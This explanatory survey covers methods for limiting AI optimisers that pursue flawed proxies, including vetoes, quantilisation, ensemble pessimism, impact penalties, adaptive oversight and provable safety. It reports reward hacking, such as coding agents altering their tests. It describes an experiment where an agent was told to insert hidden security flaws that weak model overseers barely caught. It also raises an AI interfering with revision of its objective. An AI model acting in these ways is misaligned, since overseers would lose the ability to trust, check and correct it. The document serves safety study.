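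Nobody has measured p or q. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that it might need millions or billions of them. For D to be that large, q would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. With the milder numbers above, the minimum is half a gigabyte, and language models learn from far more text than that, much of it about what people want. The theorem gives good reason to doubt that a short list of targets could be safe for an extremely capable optimiser, but it is weaker evidence that no objective learned from large amounts of data could be safe.

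The definition of catastrophe has also changed. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy replace the uninformed policy with a simpler baseline, the value if nobody deploys the AI. The lower reference point becomes the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the baseline towards this lower point. If the baseline is 100 and the lower point is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, while one that undid most of what people have built might score 20. The new definition makes it easier to distinguish an accident from a disaster, but the theorem's assumptions are no more realistic.

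### How far the results apply to real systems

Both models in their basic form assume that the designer never changes the objective. Companies revise objectives constantly, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, and a social media company that noticed its users becoming miserable could add a measure of wellbeing to its objective. This is a strong reason not to expect unlimited losses from today's recommenders. But revision works only if someone notices the harm while it is still reversible. If the coding agent's loosened limits cause no trouble until the first severe storm, the grid's operators may not discover the problem until there is a blackout.

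The assumption that attributes compete for a resource fits some cases better than others. A screen that shows one more advertisement has less room for a friend's message. But unhappy users may leave, which reduces revenue, so maximising revenue alone can still favour keeping users content. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this because more wellbeing always leaves less room for everything else. Many systems also waste resources. If all four attributes started at 4, the recommender could raise revenue and engagement to 5.8 each without changing the other two, and true utility would rise from 16 to 19.7. A delivery firm's first route planner may similarly save fuel without making anyone worse off.

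Current AI systems probably don't optimise as hard as the theorems assume. Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because it can represent only some behaviours, it learns from limited data, and developers stop training before it reaches the best possible score. After training, most systems run with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't cover these systems, which may or may not behave as if they were pursuing an objective. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign. For example, coding agents have altered the tests meant to check their work, which is the same kind of behaviour as changing the grid simulator but with much less at stake.

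Maier and colleagues nevertheless argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions and nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. The second reason is more convincing, because the theorems describe what happens in the limit and don't establish how close an AI that plans a year ahead is to that limit. The first reason goes further than the evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

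The environment can also change once people start using a system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually changed what its user liked, and found that optimising the measure could become harmful. A test on a fixed set of past users would have missed this harm because their tastes could no longer change. So a company that carefully measures its proxy's errors before release may still not know how large they will be a year later.

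## Limiting an optimiser with an incomplete model

A company can use a model to limit an optimiser even if it cannot tell how wrong the model is. The simplest way is a veto, in which the optimiser proposes options and the company rejects those that the model predicts will do harm. How well this works depends on how good the model is and how hard the optimiser searches.

### Screening options

Suppose 10% of the deals open to an AI purchasing agent are harmful. A screen catches 60% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 deals, 40 harmful and 810 harmless ones pass, so a deal picked at random from those that pass has a 4.7% chance of being harmful, down from 10%.

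But the harmful deals may score highest, for instance because they save money by ignoring a safety rule. The agent then picks a harmful deal whenever at least one gets past the screen. If it searches 50 deals, this happens 87% of the time.

| Deals searched | No screen | Screen catches 60% | Screen catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 5% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 39% |

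Five screens that each catch 60% of harmful deals would together catch 99% if their mistakes were independent, although they would also reject 41% of the harmless deals. If all five leave out the same effect, the other four don't help catch deals that do harm through that effect.

A weak screen is useful when the agent compares only a few options, or when the features that make an option harmful don't also raise its score. It is least useful against an agent that can keep revising a rejected deal until it passes.

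In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes a more elaborate veto. A company would run each candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) through many simulated futures. It would allow the policy only if the chance of breaking a constraint and the average loss in the worst runs both stayed below set limits. Duffey notes that blocking actions because of predicted harm requires trading false alarms against rare catastrophes, which is a value judgement.

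Searching over many policies weakens this veto too. Suppose an optimiser proposes 10,000 policies that each break a constraint in 0.3% of futures, and the company rejects any policy that breaks it in at least one of 1,000 simulated runs. About 500 of the policies would pass by chance, even if the simulator were perfect.

### Sampling from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A veto still lets the optimiser take the highest-scoring option that passes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, which stops the optimiser from always choosing that option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. The AI ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

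Sampling from only the top fraction of the base distribution limits the expected harm without anyone having to know which actions are harmful. Sampling from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers an AI with three possible outputs.

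| Output | True value | Proxy score | Share of ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% |

The proxy correctly ranks the first output above the second, and those two make up 98% of ordinary behaviour. But it gives the highest score to the third, which is rare and the worst of all. Gans uses the example to show how training on human feedback can go wrong when developers let a model move too far from its original behaviour. The same numbers show the effect of quantilising.

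| How the AI chooses | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of the third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| Top half | 0.621 | 0.88 | 4% |
| Top tenth | 0.624 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Top twentieth | 0.628 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Highest score only | 0.640 | 0.40 | 100% |

Taking the top half is much better than ordinary behaviour. When q is below about 6%, quantilising is worse than not optimising, even though the proxy score keeps rising. A designer who chose q by watching the proxy would therefore set it too low.

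*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism in general terms: adjusting q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), simulated agents moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each, and one faulty tile that reported a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, a quantilising agent and a standard learning agent had similar reported rewards. The quantiliser's true reward was much higher, though it varied a lot between runs. But the quantiliser's best setting depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer outside the laboratory might not know.

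If people often do something harmful that the proxy rewards, a base distribution that imitates them does not protect against it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five outputs in which ordinary behaviour has a true value of 0.31. In one version, the proxy overrates rare outputs, and moderate selection raises the true value to 0.68 before further selection lowers it towards 0.10. In the other, the proxy overrates an output that the AI can easily reach from its ordinary behaviour. A method that can change that behaviour only to a limited extent lowers the true value to 0.04 while raising the proxy score to 0.87.

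Taylor also found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The limit on expected harm applies to each decision separately, so the risk builds up over many decisions. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a catastrophic action, an AI that samples from the top hundredth could have a chance of one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the AI's chance of choosing at least one catastrophic action would be 63%, compared with 1% for the person.

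MIRI argues that a quantiliser would seldom hand its work to an unrestricted optimiser, because people rarely do this. *Embedded Agency* replies that a quantiliser has no particular reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another AI. MIRI's argument depends on such delegation being rare, so it weakens as more people pass their decisions to AI agents.

Quantilisation therefore suits tasks that people already do safely and where a moderate improvement is worth having. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about keeping an AI near a safe starting policy. Quantilisation is less suited to finding a cure for cancer, because nothing people ordinarily do produces one.

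### Pessimism across several models

Another way to limit an optimiser is to score each option with several models and distrust options on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules for combining the scores. The first takes the average, while the other two are pessimistic and take either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

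Suppose three models predict the benefit of two plans for a delivery network.

| Plan | Predictions | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Large change | 0, 9, 12 | 7 | 0 | 26 |

The large change scores higher on the average prediction. The small change scores higher on the lowest prediction, and also on the average minus a multiple of the variance, as long as the multiple is above about 0.04.

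The same idea is common in reinforcement learning from fixed data, where an AI plans with a model of the world that it cannot check by acting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula as r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty, often by how much several models disagree, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The MOReL method is stricter. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), it treats any action on which the models disagree too much as leading to a state with a large penalty that the AI cannot leave.

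Disagreement reveals an error only if the models make different errors. If all three delivery models leave out traffic accidents, they can give nearly the same score to a plan that causes many. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an ensemble is useful because models that agree on their training data can score new behaviour very differently. But training several models from different random starting points doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ on the plan the optimiser chooses.

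Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a form of pessimism that needs only one scoring model. They had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model pick the best. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. They treated a poor reproduction as a sign that the answer was unusual, and lowered its score. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was correct.

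| Test | Reward model alone: best, then with 512 answers | With pessimism: best, then with 512 answers | Pessimism without the reward score: best, then with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

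On school mathematics, pessimism removed most of the damage from searching too many answers. The other two tests are more revealing because Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on school mathematics. On those tests, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. A company with a bad enough proxy may do better to stop using it than to correct it.

These tests used a small language model and questions whose answers a computer could mark. Some of the gain may also have come from favouring answers in the required format. Yu and colleagues describe one case in which the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format near the top, and pessimism moved it close to the bottom. On a different question, pessimism moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th out of 1,000 to first. Typical answers are more likely to be right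 when a model is usually right, but typical plans for regulating a new technology have no comparable record of success.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that pessimistic training on fixed data made reasoning models exploit their reward more when they later learned from new feedback. An explicit penalty is also not always necessary. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that achieved leading results without one. It plans with models drawn at random from those that fit the data and limits how far each update can change the AI's behaviour.

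### Penalising impact

Pessimism lowers the score of options whose outcomes are uncertain under the models, while an impact penalty lowers the score of options that change the world a lot, even if their outcomes are certain. Relative reachability, one version of an impact penalty, penalises an action for making it harder to reach other states, such as one in which a vase is still intact. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises an action according to how much it would change the AI's ability to pursue a set of other goals.

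Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula for AUP. For an action a and a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing, the AI maximises

R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(a₀)

Here R is the reward for the main task, Qᵢ is how well the AI could pursue the i-th other goal after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an AI has to free up storage on a hospital's computers, and its designers also score how well it could then restore old patient records, send bills and compile statistics.

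| Action | Reward | Records | Bills | Statistics | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compress old files | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1/30 |
| Delete old files | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 12/30 |

With λ at 5, deleting the files scores 6 and compressing them scores 4.8, so the AI deletes them. With λ at 10, deleting scores 4 and compressing scores 4.7, so it compresses them. With λ above 150, it does nothing. The designers never told the AI that old records matter to patients. Deletion carries a penalty only because they included the goals of restoring records and compiling statistics.

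The formula counts increases in ability as well as decreases. An AI that gave itself administrator rights could pursue nearly every goal better, so the formula would penalise it for gaining power. But the penalty would also apply to harmless improvements, such as repairing a backup system.

When designers penalise an AI for its impact on the world, its incentives depend on the baseline they measure that impact against. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the AI has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people make themselves. Designers can instead use the world as it would have been without the AI, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017. But then a medical AI that cures a patient who would otherwise have died has an incentive to let the patient die later of something else, because that reduces its measured impact.

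Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as in the formula above, removes the incentive to undo a cure. But doing nothing is not always safe. If an AI driving a car at high speed stops steering, the car crashes, so an action that avoids the crash counts as a large impact. The comparison can also miss delayed harm. If the AI has already sent a faulty order to a factory, doing nothing now leads to the same harm as carrying on, so the AI is not penalised for failing to cancel the order.

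Penalties on individual AI systems don't prevent systemic effects, because every system can stay within its limit while the market as a whole becomes unstable.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

The hospital's designers would have had to choose λ in advance, and 5 was too low. Overman and Bayati adjust it after each action instead. They also replace the Qᵢ, which are hard to compute, with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models. The update rule is

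new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the harm rate the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel one harmful one, which is how the rule holds the long-run rate at 1 in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm rate stays below α plus a term that shrinks as the AI makes more decisions. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it requires a baseline action that never does harm, and overseers who score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no penalty weight can exclude it.

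In the main experiment, an AI coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. There was a 50% chance that the agent was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the safe baseline. Ten weaker AI models scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. For comparison, the last column shows how many problems a random choice between the most thorough patch and the baseline would be expected to solve at the same rate of flaws.

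| Rule | Patches with a flaw | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method stayed close to its targets, but it solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than the random choice would have. The overseers apparently could barely tell a flawed patch from a sound one, so the method met its target mainly by using the thorough patches less often. The results were better in a text-based game with moral choices, where a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward.

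The guarantee also depends on someone observing the harm. Overman and Bayati show that it still holds if observation is delayed by a limited amount, but the delay is measured in decisions. If harm takes five years to appear and the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, the delay is 1.8 million decisions. After ten million decisions, that delay could still add 18 percentage points to the harm rate that the proof allows. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since the penalty rises only after one has happened.

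### Revising the objective

The update rule changes how cautious the AI is, but not its objective. Designers can also change the objective when they discover that it omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theorems showing how omitted attributes get worse, and they also work out when revising the objective helps.

They first show that if nothing is known about how the AI improves its proxy, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee, because it might destroy a great deal of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue. To get a more useful result, they assume the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise one in the proxy.

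An efficient AI is certain to improve matters under two further conditions. The proxy must contain the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource they use, and the AI must not change the world too much before the designers update the proxy.

In the social network example with four attributes, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, which gives a true utility of 16. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, so an extra unit of revenue initially uses much less of the resource than an extra unit of wellbeing. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right proxy at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, true utility is at its maximum of 20 and the designers should stop optimising.

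Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 a week. The AI reaches the best state after eight weeks and reduces diversity and wellbeing to zero after about twelve. A company that reviews the objective every four weeks can stop the AI at week eight, but one that reviews it every 13 weeks finds a network worse than the original.

Impact avoidance guarantees that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility, provided the AI holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the included attributes correctly. On the social network, however, this rules out any gain, because fixing diversity and wellbeing at 7 each leaves no resources to raise the total of revenue and engagement above its starting level.

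Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resource, and the AI holds the others constant. The AI could first trade wellbeing for revenue until both reach 5, which raises true utility to 18, and then do the same with diversity and engagement, which raises true utility to 20. The proof assumes diminishing returns and no sudden jumps in how one attribute trades against another.

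The designers still need to know how much every attribute matters at each step, including wellbeing, which they left out because it was hard to measure. They also cannot add or protect an attribute they have not thought of. And the AI must not interfere with the revision, which may be hard to ensure if the revision would lower its score on the current objective.

### Proving safety against a world model

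*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes ruling out harm before an AI acts, whereas revision corrects a mistake after it has started to show. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model. A proof can cover all the futures that a model allows, whereas Duffey's simulations sample some of them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded a programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for this approach.

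The main objection is that the proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose an AI controls a battery that supports a local electricity grid, and in its model demand never rises by more than 5% in a minute. A verifier proves that the battery can always cover such a rise. Then a data centre switches from its own generators to the grid, and demand jumps by 8%. The power goes out even though the proof contains no mistake.

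An optimiser makes this worse, as it did with the purchasing agent. Suppose verification removes every plan that is harmful according to the model, but 1% of all plans do harm through a cause the model omits. If those plans score highest, an AI that searches 50 plans will choose one of them 39% of the time, and the proof does not reduce that risk.

Designers can broaden the model, for example by allowing demand to rise by anything up to 10% a minute. A proof would then cover more of what could happen but require a larger battery. If the model put no limit on the rise, no battery would be large enough to pass. λ and q involve the same trade-off between safety and usefulness, but a range of physical demand is easier to discuss with an engineer.

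The approach is therefore most promising where the relevant effects are physical, fast and well measured. A specification for the battery can refer to voltage, but a companion chatbot would require a mathematical definition of harm to a child and a world model that predicts how years of conversation affect friendships. For the economy, GATE and DICE-AI differ on whether machines can eventually replace people in every task, so a proof that a policy is safe in one doesn't carry over to the other.

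A monitor can close part of the remaining gap by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simple backup controller when they differ. Overman and Bayati's method needs no world model, but it responds only after somebody has observed harm. A monitor could respond earlier, as soon as demand rose by more than 5% within a minute. It would not detect doctors gradually losing their skills unless the model included those skills and somebody had found a way to measure them.
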